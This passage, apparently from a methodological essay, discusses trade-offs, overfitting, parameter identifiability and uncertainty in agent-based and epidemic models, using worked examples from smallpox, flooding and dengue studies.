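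Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that the counterexample does not apply to Levins's claim, which was about the practice of building models. Biological systems are complex and human abilities are limited, so scientists have to trade the three aims against one another even if logic doesn't force them to. The philosopher Michael Weisberg also defended Levins, reading the 1966 paper as a justification for using several idealised models.

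Hasnes-Beninson (2024) goes further in *A strategy to what end?*, arguing that Levins never claimed the three aims can't all be maximised, only that the resulting model would be unmanageable. The sentence from 1966 supports this reading, since it is about "manageable models". But in 1993 Levins restated his claim without the word "manageable", writing that "it is not possible to maximize generality, realism and precision simultaneously". He seems to have held the stronger view as well, or at least not to have distinguished between the two.

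If the limits are practical, faster computers and better data would let a modeller have more generality, realism and precision at once. Nobody could then reject a model in advance just because it is detailed. A critic would have to show that its builders lacked the data to fit it or could not understand its results. Levins made a claim of this kind in 1993, when he wrote that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones, but he gave no figures to support it.

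### What agreement between models can prove

Orzack and Sober also rejected robustness analysis as a way to establish truth. According to Levins, they distinguished three cases. If we know that one model in a set is true, any result that all the models imply is also true. If we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't establish the result. Simplified models are all false if taken literally, so agreement among them seems worthless. Orzack and Sober also worried that the method was supposed to produce knowledge without observation.

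Levins replied that they had misdescribed the argument. Each model has a core, C, which all the models share, and a variable part, V, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. C together with V₁ implies the result R.
2. C together with V₂ also implies R, and so does C with every other V in the set.
3. If the set contains every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C by itself implies R.

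In practice the set is never complete, and confidence in the conclusion depends on how wide a range the set covers. Modellers need observations first to choose a plausible core and later to test what follows from it.

On this account, robustness analysis can show which assumption a result depends on, but Orzack and Sober are right that it can't show the assumption is true. Plutynski takes a middle position, calling the method "if not confirmation, then something near enough" when scientists can show that the false assumptions make no difference.

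The models in the smallpox comparison that McKenzie described differed in whether they used equations or simulated individuals, but they shared core assumptions about parameter ranges. Their agreement about prompt tracing therefore supports the advice only if those ranges are right. Burke's team varied the layout of their towns. A stronger test would also have varied the number of workplaces, the number of daily contacts and the way people react to an outbreak. Epidemiologists also often average the forecasts of several models, but they do so to reduce error, not to find out which assumption produces a result.

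### A proof about precision and generality

The practical reading leaves open whether any trade-off follows from logic alone. John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg took up this question in *The structure of tradeoffs in model building* (2009). They began by separating claims that earlier writers had run together:

- In a strict trade-off, raising one quality always lowers the other.
- In an increase trade-off, the two qualities can't rise together, although one may rise while the other stays the same.
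- In a Levins trade-off, the two can't both be at their maximum, although they may rise together below it.

They also described a weaker relation, simple attenuation, in which more of one quality makes the other harder to achieve. A pair of models in which generality and realism rise together, such as the nested equations, rules out a strict trade-off and an increase trade-off between the two qualities, but not a Levins trade-off.

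They next distinguish a model's actual targets from its possible targets. Actual targets are the real systems the model applies to, and possible targets include systems that could exist but don't. Possible targets can matter to a government too, because next year's epidemic may be unlike any so far.

The proof is about the precision of a model's parameters. One description of a population gives its growth rate as 1.5 ± 0.1, and another gives it as 1.50 ± 0.01. Any population that fits the second description also fits the first, but a population with a growth rate of 1.55 fits only the first. Narrowing the range excludes some possible targets and adds none, so precision and generality over possible targets are in a strict trade-off.

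The result for actual targets is slightly weaker and is called an increase trade-off. If no real population has a rate between 1.4 and 1.49 or between 1.51 and 1.6, the narrow description applies to as many real populations as the wide one, though it can never apply to more.

The argument is sound, but it applies only when one range lies inside the other and both descriptions must meet the same standard of accuracy. A growth rate of 2.00 ± 0.01 is more precise than 1.5 ± 0.1 but lies outside that range, so it might fit more real populations if many of them grow at about 2.00.

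The proof concerns precision, not realism. Its two descriptions contain the same causes and differ only in how tightly they specify one number, so the proof doesn't imply that a model becomes less general when a modeller adds households, a river or a rule about visible symptoms. It also doesn't cover the precision of predictions. An agent-based model can have an exact value for every parameter and still produce widely scattered results because of its random draws.

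In *Tradeoffs in model-building* (2011), Matthewson added that how much trade-offs matter depends on the systems that scientists study. If the systems are all alike, a precise description of one fits the rest, so precision doesn't reduce generality. Biological populations differ a great deal from one another, as do cities, so trade-offs matter more in modelling them.

### Frameworks and fitted models

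The nested equations and the growth-rate proof seem to conflict, but in agent-based modelling they usually apply to different things. A framework resembles the nested equations, while a fitted model resembles the narrow description.

A modeller can add detail to a framework without making it less general. Suppose someone adds income to Benenson's simulation of Yaffo, with a weight w for how much households care about their neighbours' incomes. With w = 0, the program does exactly what it did before, so the larger framework can represent every city that the smaller one could, as well as cities where people sort themselves by income.

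A framework with open parameters can't predict anything about a particular city. To make a prediction, the modeller has to choose a value for w, and the fitted model then applies only where that value holds. Orzack and Sober knew that a model with specified parameter values is less general than the same model without them. By Levins's account, they called this point trivial, whereas he thought that generality is lost at every step towards a fully specified model. The point is important for policy prediction because only a fitted model can give a government a forecast for its own population.

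As a rough illustration, suppose that each value fitted to one city has an 80 percent chance of being close enough for the next city, that these chances are independent, and that every value must be close enough for the prediction to hold. A model with one fitted value then transfers 80 percent of the time, a model with five transfers 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and a model with ten transfers 11 percent of the time.

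Real models can do better than this because some values hardly affect the prediction and others can be looked up. The Columbia River's course may be a value of the first kind in the Portland model. Household size is an example of the second. A simple epidemic model fitted to one city has a single infection rate, which combines the biology of the disease with the size of that city's households, so it will be wrong for a city with larger households. If a more detailed model represents households separately, the modeller can take their sizes from the new city's census and keep the biological values. In this case, detail makes the model easier to apply to another city, provided that the modeller has separated what differs between cities from what stays the same and can measure what differs.

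The argument from nested models applies only when the modeller adds detail in a way that keeps the simpler model available. If the added detail is a weight for income, setting the weight to zero recovers the simpler model. But if a programmer replaces one rule for choosing a home with a completely different one, there may be no parameter value that restores the old behaviour, in which case the new framework doesn't contain the old one.

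One model can also contain another as a special case without being a useful substitute for it. Sending all 1.5 million agents in the Portland simulation to the same building all day would mix the population more or less evenly. The simulation would then contain a rough version of Kaplan's model, but nobody would choose to study an evenly mixed city that way.

### Measurements from one place

Fitted models are often tied to one target partly because of the data available. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on how models represent the world and neglected the resources available to modellers. Scientists want parameters they can compare with available measurements and models they can use in many settings. But measurements come from particular systems, often at a different scale from the one scientists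 want to understand. Ecologists, for example, want to understand changes over decades and large areas, but a ten-year field study counts as long, and few experiments cover more than a few hectares.

Rice illustrates the two extremes with examples from biology. Kenneth Wilson ran eight sets of experiments on a beetle to test models of how many eggs a female lays on one seed. The experiments covered factors such as competition between larvae, the females' age and the time needed to lay. The models were closely tied to the data, but the data came from a single population of one species. At the other extreme, the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection uses a measure of fitness that applies to any population, but he admitted that the information needed to calculate it for a real one would always be lacking. There may be more genetic types to measure than there are organisms.

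The trade-off is a case of simple attenuation, but Rice describes an exception. Physicists who study materials often use quantities at a scale between single particles and the whole object. These quantities are stable enough to measure and depend little on what happens at smaller scales, so the same model works for many materials. In such cases a model can become both easier to test and more widely applicable.

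Rice points out that scientists often apply models to systems they describe inaccurately. A model can therefore be widely applicable in this sense without meeting the same standard of accuracy for every system. The inaccuracy may be harmless when the aim is to explore an idea, but a health ministry needs to know that the model's predictions will hold in its own country.

Disease modellers have often had few measurements to work with. *A systematic review of mathematical models of mosquito-borne pathogen transmission* covers 388 models, and in 318 of them the researchers either used no data or used data to estimate only one or two parameters at a time. The review also describes a problem with working out how much detail is enough, because a modeller first needs a model with too much detail and enough data to fit it.

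At least one quantity in smallpox models may resemble the physicists' exception. The number of infections a patient causes before the rash appears depends partly on the disease itself, so an estimate from an African epidemic can inform a model of an American city. It also depends on how people live, but probably less than the number of people sharing a room does. A modeller would have to measure room sharing again in each city.

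## How added parameters outrun the data available to fit them

Calibration often works well when a model has only one or two values that nobody can measure directly. Each additional unknown has to be estimated from the same data, and calibration can then go wrong even if the model fits the data closely. The fitted values may reflect noise in the data, or very different values may fit equally well.

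### How a better fit can give worse predictions

Suppose a health agency wants to use this year's infections in ten districts to predict next year's. A simple model has one infection rate for all the districts, while a more detailed model has a separate rate for each. In every district, infections per 1,000 people vary by chance around a true rate, with a standard deviation of 4 (a variance of 16).

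The detailed model fits this year's figures perfectly, because the modeller can set each district's rate to that district's figure. But each figure includes chance variation that won't recur next year. The simple model uses the average of the ten figures, in which most of the chance variation cancels out. The table gives the average squared error to expect from each model.

| True rates in the districts | Model | Error on this year's data | Error on next year's data |
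|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | one rate | 14.4 | 17.6 |
| all the same | ten rates | 0 | 32 |
| typically 6 above or below average | one rate | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| typically 6 above or below average | ten rates | 0 | 32 |

If the districts are alike, the detailed model fits the past better but predicts worse, which is called overfitting. If the districts differ as much as in the last two rows, the detailed model predicts better, because ignoring real differences adds more error than fitting some chance variation. The agency can't tell which case it is in from the error on this year's data, because that error is lower with ten rates in both cases.

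In simple models like these, the expected gap between the two errors is 2pσ²/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations and σ² is the variance of the chance variation. Here, each extra parameter widens the expected gap by 2 × 16/10 = 3.2. The formula doesn't apply exactly to most agent-based models, because their outputs depend on parameters in more complicated ways, but the gap arises for the same reason.

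### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians describe this problem by dividing a model's expected error into three parts. Let the outcome be y = f + ε, where f is the part that the real process determines and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂ be the model's prediction after calibration. A different sample from the same process would have led to a slightly different f̂. Averaged over all the samples that might have arisen, the squared error is

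E[(y − f̂)²] = (E[f̂] − f)² + E[(f̂ − E[f̂])²] + σ².

The first term is the square of the bias, which is the distance between the model's average prediction and the truth. A model that leaves out an important cause usually has high bias. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. The third is the noise, which no model can remove. The formula comes from writing the error as (f − E[f̂]) + (E[f̂] − f̂) + ε and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because f̂ varies around its own mean and the new noise is unrelated to the sample used to fit the model.

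Adding a parameter for a real cause tends to reduce bias and increase variance. For example, if a simple model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, and a detailed model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 12, then the expected squared error, leaving out noise, is 10 for the simple model and 13 for the detailed one.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
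| Simple model | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 |
| Detailed model | 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Variance is typically inversely proportional to the amount of data, so quadrupling the data cuts it to a quarter. The bias stays the same, because more data can't add a cause that the model leaves out. The detailed model starts to predict better than the simpler one once the modeller has about 1.4 times the original data. Whether a model has too many parameters therefore depends on how much data is available to fit them.

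The extra data have to contain new information. Counting the same patients daily instead of weekly gives seven times as many numbers but far less than seven times as much evidence. A model's bias also depends on the question it is used to answer. Leaving out schools, for example, may hardly matter until a government asks about closing them.

### An experiment with flooded houses

Real data can't show directly whether calibration found the right parameter values, because nobody knows what those are. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, therefore generated artificial data with a model whose values they had chosen themselves. Their agents live on parcels of land beside a river and may abandon their homes. Each year a resident leaves with probability

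P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁r + β₂v)),

where r is how often the parcel flooded over the previous ten years and v is the share of neighbouring parcels that are vacant. A vacant parcel gets a new resident with probability α each year. The simpler model leaves out β₂v, so its residents ignore their neighbours. It has three parameters (β₀, β₁ and α), and the detailed model has four.

The researchers generated the data with the four-parameter model, using β₀ = −6, β₁ = 20, β₂ = 4 and α = 0.01. With these values, a resident with no recent floods and no vacant parcels nearby has about a 0.25 percent chance of leaving in a year. One flood in ten years raises this to 1.8 percent. Vacancies on half the neighbouring parcels have the same effect, because 20 × 0.1 and 4 × 0.5 both equal 2. The flood and the vacancies together raise the chance to 12 percent.

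Srikrishnan and Keller then calibrated both models on data from 25, 50 or 100 parcels over 10, 25 or 50 years. The individual data recorded whether each parcel was occupied in each year, and the aggregate data gave only the total number of vacant parcels each year. The largest data set contained 5,000 individual records but only 50 totals. They used Bayesian calibration, which starts with a prior distribution and updates it using the data. The prior describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data are considered.

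Small data sets were enough to narrow down the parameter values of the three-parameter model, but 25 parcels were too few for the four-parameter model, even with 50 years of records. Observing more parcels generally helped more than observing them for longer.

But some residents had left because their neighbours had gone, and the simpler model omitted this mechanism. It could only be calibrated by attributing those departures to floods. This made the simulated residents too sensitive to flooding, so the model overestimated how many parcels would be vacant in later years. More data revealed this error but couldn't correct it. Once there were enough data to calibrate the four-parameter model, it fitted better than the simpler one.

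The kind of data also mattered. Even 50 years of totals from 100 parcels left the estimate of the flood coefficient, β₁, close to the prior. Individual records from 50 or 100 parcels gave at least strong evidence for the influence of neighbours, however long the record, while totals gave essentially none. The pattern of abandonment shows whether vacancies spread from one parcel to the next, but many different patterns produce the same total.

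Even with individual data, the estimates of the flood and neighbour coefficients had a correlation of −0.66. Residents who were less sensitive to floods but more sensitive to their neighbours could produce much the same departures. This would matter to a council choosing between a flood wall and a programme to fill empty houses. A modeller who varied one coefficient at a time would miss this correlation.

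The experiment was easier than real calibration in one important respect, because one of the two models was exactly right. It also covered only one artificial settlement with one simulated history, so 25 parcels isn't a general threshold. Still, the result shows that a data set large enough to fit three parameters can be too small to fit four, and that leaving out the fourth can also lead to wrong predictions.

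### Different values that fit equally well

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can single out its value. It is structurally unidentifiable if the way the model is built would prevent even perfect data from doing so. It is practically unidentifiable if perfect data would be sufficient but the actual data are too few, too noisy or of the wrong kind. Modellers use the term equifinality when different parameter values, or different rules, match the observations equally well.

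A small example shows why this matters for policy. Suppose each case of a disease infects 1.5 other people on average, and a model divides these infections between schools and everywhere else. Two sets of values are possible:

| | Infections per case in schools | Infections per case elsewhere | Successive generations of cases, schools open | Successive generations of cases, schools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
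| Set A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100, 150, 225, 338 | 100, 60, 36, 22 |
| Set B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 100, 150, 225, 338 | 100, 120, 144, 173 |

With schools open, parameter sets A and B give identical case numbers. If schools close and pupils don't meet elsewhere, the epidemic dies out under set A but keeps growing under set B. More weeks of case numbers with schools open would not help choose between the sets, because any two values that add up to 1.5 fit perfectly. A survey of where patients caught the disease or case numbers from a school holiday could help. Merging the two parameters into one would make calibration easy, but the model could then no longer predict the effect of closing schools.

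In *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, Kao and Eisenberg (2018) fitted a model of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, to weekly case counts from a 2010 epidemic in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The model tracks totals of people and mosquitoes rather than individual agents, and it had only six parameters to fit. Perfect data could in principle determine all six, but the case counts could not. For example, a higher rate of transmission from mosquitoes to people could compensate for a lower rate from people to mosquitoes.

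They then took two sets of values that fitted the epidemic about equally well and simulated a common control measure, removing 10 percent of mosquito larvae and pupae each day. The epidemic hardly shrank with the first set but died out early with the second. This is probably because the fitted death rate of these immature mosquitoes was 4.18 per day in the first set and 0.15 in the second, so the extra removal added little to the first rate but a lot to the second.

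The two parameter sets nevertheless gave almost the same basic reproduction number, 1.30 and 1.33. Policymakers could therefore use the case numbers to answer some questions, such as roughly how many people to vaccinate, but not whether removing larvae would work. Adding simulated mosquito counts barely helped, even though the counts were daily and free of noise. The whole model became identifiable only when Kao and Eisenberg fixed at least four of the six parameters, which in practice would mean measuring them in the laboratory or the field.

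Agent-based models can have the same problem in their rules. In *Structural Sculpting*, Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz (2025) used a computer search to add, remove and reorder the procedures in a model of how Dutch households adopt solar panels. Several quite different arrangements fit the provinces' adoption curves well. Varying only the parameters of one of these versions would not reveal the others. *Validation and Equifinality* points out that models that fit the same observations can make different predictions when conditions change, and policies are usually meant to change conditions.

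### How often calibration fails to recover parameters

In *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, Carrella (2021) measured how common these failures are. He collected 41 simulation models, 21 of them agent-based, and tested nine methods of estimating their parameters. For each model he drew parameter values at random, ran the simulation and recorded summaries of the output. He then used each method to estimate the parameter values of held-out runs from their summaries.

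Carrella's score compares a method's error with the error from always guessing the parameter's average value. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on that guess. He counted a parameter as unidentified if the best of the nine methods scored below 0.3, and as a serious failure if it scored below 0.1. Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one serious failure. He reports that 14 had at least one unidentified parameter, although his model-by-model results list 15. In those results, 33 of 98 parameters were unidentified, including 17 serious failures.

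| Agent-based model | Parameters | Unidentified | Seriously unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a practice within an organisation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Extended Schelling model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Masks during COVID-19 in the US | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sugarscape, an artificial society | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom-up model of an economy | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the failures, since one model failed with two parameters while another succeeded with five. Carrella found several causes. In a model of the Anasazi, a people of the ancient American Southwest, both the basic fertility rate and the maximum fertile age affect population growth, so population totals can't separate their effects. In the COVID-19 model, the share of people wearing N95 masks ranged only from 0 to 5 percent, too little to have a visible effect on the epidemic. In a model of Ebola, the effect of contact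 tracing was hard to detect because a serum's effectiveness and the delay in giving it mattered much more.

Some of these failures are harmless. If a parameter hardly affects any result, its exact value doesn't matter, and Carrella notes that this can be useful information for policy. But the parameter may begin to matter under a new policy. For example, simulating a government plan to give everyone an N95 mask would take the COVID-19 model far outside the 0 to 5 percent range.

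A parameter can also go unrecovered because of the method used, since every method in the test missed at least one parameter that another could recover. Switching from the worst method to the best raised the score by 0.32 on average, while quadrupling the number of simulation runs raised it by only 0.04. Zosh, Dhameja and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo Tests for Identification of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, similarly found that the parameters of their two example models were recoverable, but that accuracy depended heavily on the search method and its settings. Modellers should therefore try several methods before concluding that the data are inadequate.

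Carrella expects failures to be more common in practice, because he assumed good data in his tests. In the model of an organisation, for instance, he assumed that an observer could measure each employee's threshold for adopting a new practice. He also assumed that each model was true, so a model can pass every test and still describe the real world poorly.

### The objection from machine learning

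Machine learning seems to contradict the case against large numbers of parameters, since neural networks can have more parameters than data points and still predict new cases well. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2025), in *From reductionism to realism*, mention this success when they argue that biologists should use detailed simulations more, including agent-based models, and care less about simplicity.

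*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and gives an example in which polynomials are fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line is too rigid to predict well, a cubic predicts well, and a polynomial of degree 20 overfits, but one of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters increases.

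The explanation lies in how the computer chooses the parameters. Once there are more parameters than data points, infinitely many settings can fit the data perfectly, and common fitting procedures tend to choose one with small values, which gives a smooth curve. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined well-known examples of double descent outside neural networks by calculating the effective number of parameters, a measure of how flexibly the fitted model responds to data. This number stopped rising when the second descent began, and when they plotted the error against it, the familiar U-shaped curve returned. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a related explanation for neural networks: larger networks can reach solutions that fit equally well but are easier to compress.

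Suppose the modeller keeps all ten district rates but moves each one halfway from its observed figure to the overall average. The expected error next year is 21.2 if the districts are alike, compared with 32 for ten unrestricted rates. If the districts typically differ from the average by 6, the expected error is 30.2, lower than for either of the original models. The model still has ten parameters, but its effective number of parameters is 5.5.

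Counting parameters is a poor way to judge the risk of overfitting. Agent-based modellers can restrict their parameters by using prior distributions that favour plausible values. A model can also be very detailed without having many parameters to fit. For example, the 1.5 million daily timetables in the Portland smallpox model came from census data and a traffic simulator, not from calibration to an epidemic.

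But machine learning's success depends on conditions that policy simulations often don't meet. Researchers usually test a network on new cases that resemble the ones it learned from, such as more handwritten digits from the same collection. A policy may create situations that appear nowhere in the data. Dubova and colleagues themselves call it an open question how well these very large models generalise to entirely new settings.

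Preferring small values may not help an agent-based model either. It makes sense for a curve because small coefficients usually make the curve smoother, but there is no reason to expect a disease's incubation period, or people's attachment to their neighbours, to be as small as the data allow. A useful restriction on these parameters has to come from knowledge of the disease or the people.

Policy predictions rely on what the parameters of an agent-based model represent. A neural network can recognise digits with many different combinations of parameter values, and it doesn't matter which it uses if the answers are right. To simulate closing schools, however, a modeller sets the school parameter to zero. Sets A and B in the school example predict equally well while schools stay open, so accurate predictions for that period would not show which set gives the right advice about closing them.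 Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues consider the ability to test interventions an advantage of agent-based models over opaque neural networks. If so, the predictive success of neural networks is weak evidence that detailed agent-based models get interventions right. The same researchers also warn that modellers often choose many hidden parameters by hand and may adjust the rules until the model produces the behaviour they expect.

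Large models don't always do better at ordinary prediction either. Dubova and colleagues report little evidence that complex models predict reoffending or how disadvantaged families will fare better than models with a few important variables do. They don't conclude that simple models are generally best, because a model that leaves out an important factor can fail badly. Srikrishnan and Keller's three-parameter model is an example.

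### What newer calibration methods can and can't fix

Much recent research aims to make calibration faster and to show how uncertain its results are. In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than methods that search for a single best fit, but concluded that calibrating large models definitively would require further advances.

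In neural posterior estimation, a newer approach, the modeller runs the simulation with many different parameter values and trains a neural network on the results. Given real data, the network returns a probability distribution over the parameter values that could have produced them. The trained network can do this for new data without starting again, but its estimates may be poor if the data come from conditions unlike those it was trained on. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a way to adjust the network with a limited number of extra simulations. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026) also describes a method intended to make better use of each run.

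These methods reduce the computing needed, but they can't add information that the data lack. In the school example, a perfect method would return every pair of values that adds up to 1.5. This would show the uncertainty that a single best fit hides, but the government still wouldn't know whether closing schools would end the epidemic. Any preference for some pairs over others would come entirely from the prior. A narrow range of estimates can also be inaccurate. The data quickly narrowed the estimates for Srikrishnan and Keller's three-parameter model, but the estimate of how strongly residents reacted to floods was too high.

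Modellers can also keep many good fits instead of one. Williams, Guikema and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing model equifinality for robust policy analysis in complex socio-environmental systems*, warn that ignoring equifinality can mislead modellers about the range of effects a policy might have. Their method searches for parameter sets that fit well but differ from one another, then simulates the policy with all of them. Carrella welcomes the idea in a blog post, *Genetic algorithms for under-identified models* (2020), but objects to summarising the results with a median and an interval. The search doesn't establish how probable each parameter set is, so results near the median are not necessarily more likely than the others.

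Carrella saw three ways to proceed. Modellers can assign prior probabilities to the sets, if they can defend them. They can group the sets into scenarios and plan for each, or they can trust only the conclusions that hold under all the sets. In the school example, sets A and B both imply that closing schools would slow the epidemic, but they differ on whether it would end the epidemic.

Modellers need different data to settle such a disagreement. Some values need no calibration because, as Platt notes, modellers can read them directly from records, as with the ages of homeowners. Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Equifinality in Agent-based Modeling*, calibrated a model of people walking indoors against three kinds of data in turn: how many squares of a grid each person crossed, how many people were in each square over time on a fine grid, and the same counts on a coarse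 grid. This could rule out parameter values that matched the crowding but not the individual routes.

Hesam, Pijpers and colleagues (2023) added individual records to an epidemic model with 17 million agents. They report that models which match national totals often do poorly at a finer scale. Using the individual records while calibrating to national statistics made their model 36 percent more accurate, on average, at reproducing what happened in smaller areas. The model could still be wrong about what a new policy would change.

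## How added detail can widen the range of predictions

When the data leave a parameter uncertain, every prediction that depends on it is uncertain too. A detailed model usually has more uncertain parameters than a simple one, so it may predict a wider range of outcomes for a policy. The difference depends on how the parameters combine and on whether the simple model includes the same uncertainties or omits them.

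### From uncertain inputs to a range of outputs

Suppose 100 people have a disease and each case infects R others on average. The tenth generation of infection then has 100 × R¹⁰ new cases. That is about 5,800 if R is 1.5, but 2,900 if R is 1.4 and 11,000 if R is 1.6. An uncertainty of 7 percent either way in R becomes a nearly fourfold range in predicted new cases because the model multiplies by R ten times.

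Most agent-based models can't be reduced to a formula like this, so modellers find the range by simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draw a value from each, run the model and record the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is, given those distributions. Benenson's 100 runs of the Yaffo model, by contrast, measured only the effect of chance.

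Modellers often compare the spread of outputs of different sizes using the coefficient of variation, or relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A relative spread of 0.3 means that results typically differ from their average by about 30 percent.

### How much each parameter contributes

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. Take a model with output y and three independent uncertain parameters, x₁, x₂ and x₃. To find the first-order effect of x₁, a modeller fixes x₁ at one value, averages the output over the possible values of the other two, and repeats this for other values of x₁. The first-order effect is the variance of these averages as a share of the total variance:

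S₁ = Var(E[y | x₁]) / Var(y).

An interaction effect is the share that two or more parameters cause jointly, over and above their separate effects. For example, extra contacts between people add more infections when each contact is more likely to pass on the disease. With three parameters, all the shares add up to one:

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1.

The total effect of x₁ is the sum of all the shares that involve it, so T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

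Suppose y is the product of the three parameters, and each has a mean of 1 and a relative spread of 0.3. The variance of y is (1 + 0.3²)³ − 1 = 0.295, which gives a relative spread of 0.54. Each parameter contributes 0.09 by itself, so the three first-order effects account for about 92 percent of the variance. Interactions between pairs account for about 8 percent, and the interaction of all three for less than 1 percent.

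### Effective dimensions

Many scientists expect a more detailed model to give sharper estimates. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, argue that the opposite usually happens when there are no data to validate the model. They count a model's effective dimensions, which can be far fewer than its parameters, in two ways:

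- k_t is the number of parameters whose total effect exceeds 5 percent of the variance.
- k_s describes how complicated the interactions are. It is the smallest number for which effects involving at most that many parameters explain 99 percent of the variance. If k_s is 1, the parameters act almost separately.

The thresholds of 5 and 99 percent are conventions. The table applies both measures to simple combinations of independent factors, each with a mean of 1 and a relative spread of 0.3.

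| Output | k_t | k_s | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Product of three factors | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Product of six factors | 6 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Average of six factors | 6 | 1 | 0.12 |

The last two outputs have the same number of influential parameters, but the range of the average is only about a seventh as wide as that of the product. This is because errors compound in a product, whereas in an average, factors that are too high tend to cancel factors that are too low.

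### Tests on artificial functions and epidemic models

Puy and colleagues first tested their argument on a standard mathematical function with randomly chosen coefficients. The relative spread of its output tended to rise with both k_t and k_s. This was bound to happen, because the function is a product of independent factors that each have a mean of 1:

y = ∏ (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ),

where each xᵢ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying by another such factor always increases the relative spread. The coefficient aᵢ determines by how much, since a factor has a relative spread of 0.58 when aᵢ is 0 but only 0.006 when aᵢ is 99. The team chose values of 0 or 1 about 70 percent of the time in order to favour functions with strong interactions.

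For a broader test, they next built a meta-model, a program that generates other models, and used it to create more than two million models. It randomly chose among 13 types of relationship between an input and the output, then added interactions. Uncertainty tended to grow when parameters and high-order interactions increased together. Adding interactions also increased uncertainty when the number of parameters was fixed at 15. But adding parameters without the high-order interactions did not necessarily increase it, and models with different effective dimensions sometimes had the same variance.

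The team then examined three published models of COVID-19, all of which track totals instead of individual agents. The simplest represents infection, recovery and the loss of immunity. Another adds vaccination, and the most detailed distinguishes between people who have had one dose and those who have had two.

| Epidemic model | k_s | Uncertainty of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Waning immunity only | 2 | generally the lowest |
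| With vaccination | 3 | almost the same as the simplest model |
| With one-dose and two-dose immunity | at least 4 for most outputs | the highest, especially later in the epidemic |

The most detailed model fits the argument well, but adding vaccination to the simplest model raised its effective dimensions and hardly changed the uncertainty. A modeller therefore can't infer the width of the range of predictions from k_s alone.

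Puy and colleagues suggest using the simplest model to study how infections might develop, and the one with basic vaccination to study the effect of vaccines. They argue that the extra detail in the third model doesn't help to clarify what to do. Whether it helps depends on the decision. A government that is short of vaccine may have to choose between giving many people one dose and giving fewer people two. The third model represents this choice, and its wide range of predictions may correctly show officials that nobody knows which option is better.

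### When detail narrows the range

Added detail can also limit the range of an output. In Orzack and Sober's equations for population growth, for example, adding crowding changes dN/dt = rN to dN/dt = rN + αN².

Suppose a population starts at 1,000 and its annual growth rate r is somewhere between 0.08 and 0.12. After 100 years, the simpler model predicts between 3 million and 163 million, a 55-fold range. If the model also includes crowding, with α uncertain by 20 percent either way around −0.000001, it predicts between about 65,000 and 150,000, a little more than a twofold range. The range is narrower despite the extra uncertain parameter because crowding stops the errors in r from compounding. An epidemic model in which agents stay at home when many people are ill could have a similar effect. In both cases, the narrower range is justified only if the added mechanism is real.

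Correlated parameters can also keep the range narrow. In the earlier school example, infections per case were between 0.3 and 0.9 in schools and between 0.6 and 1.2 elsewhere, but case numbers fixed their total at 1.5. If a modeller draws the two values independently, the total can be anything from 0.9 to 2.1. The simulated epidemic may then die out or double with each generation, even though the data rule out both while schools are open. Even with the total fixed at 1.5, the effect of closing schools remains uncertain.

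Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, cite the analysis by Puy's team and agree that complexity can increase uncertainty, but add that limits on the inputs and correlations between them can reduce a model's effective dimensions. They also explain why a single run with best-guess values becomes less informative as a model grows. With 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its mean. With 250 such inputs, the chance is about the same that at least one will be more than three standard deviations away.

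Better data can narrow the range too. *Simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic on the social network of Slovenia* (2020) fixed one group of model inputs at a time to see how much the forecasts narrowed. In an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the way the virus spreads between people narrowed the forecasts most. Fixing the social network and the initial infections helped only in the early stage. The paper nevertheless suggests that a more realistic social network would do most to reduce the uncertainty. If so, measured detail could narrow the range by replacing a vague assumption with a more precise one.

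### How a narrow range can hide uncertainty

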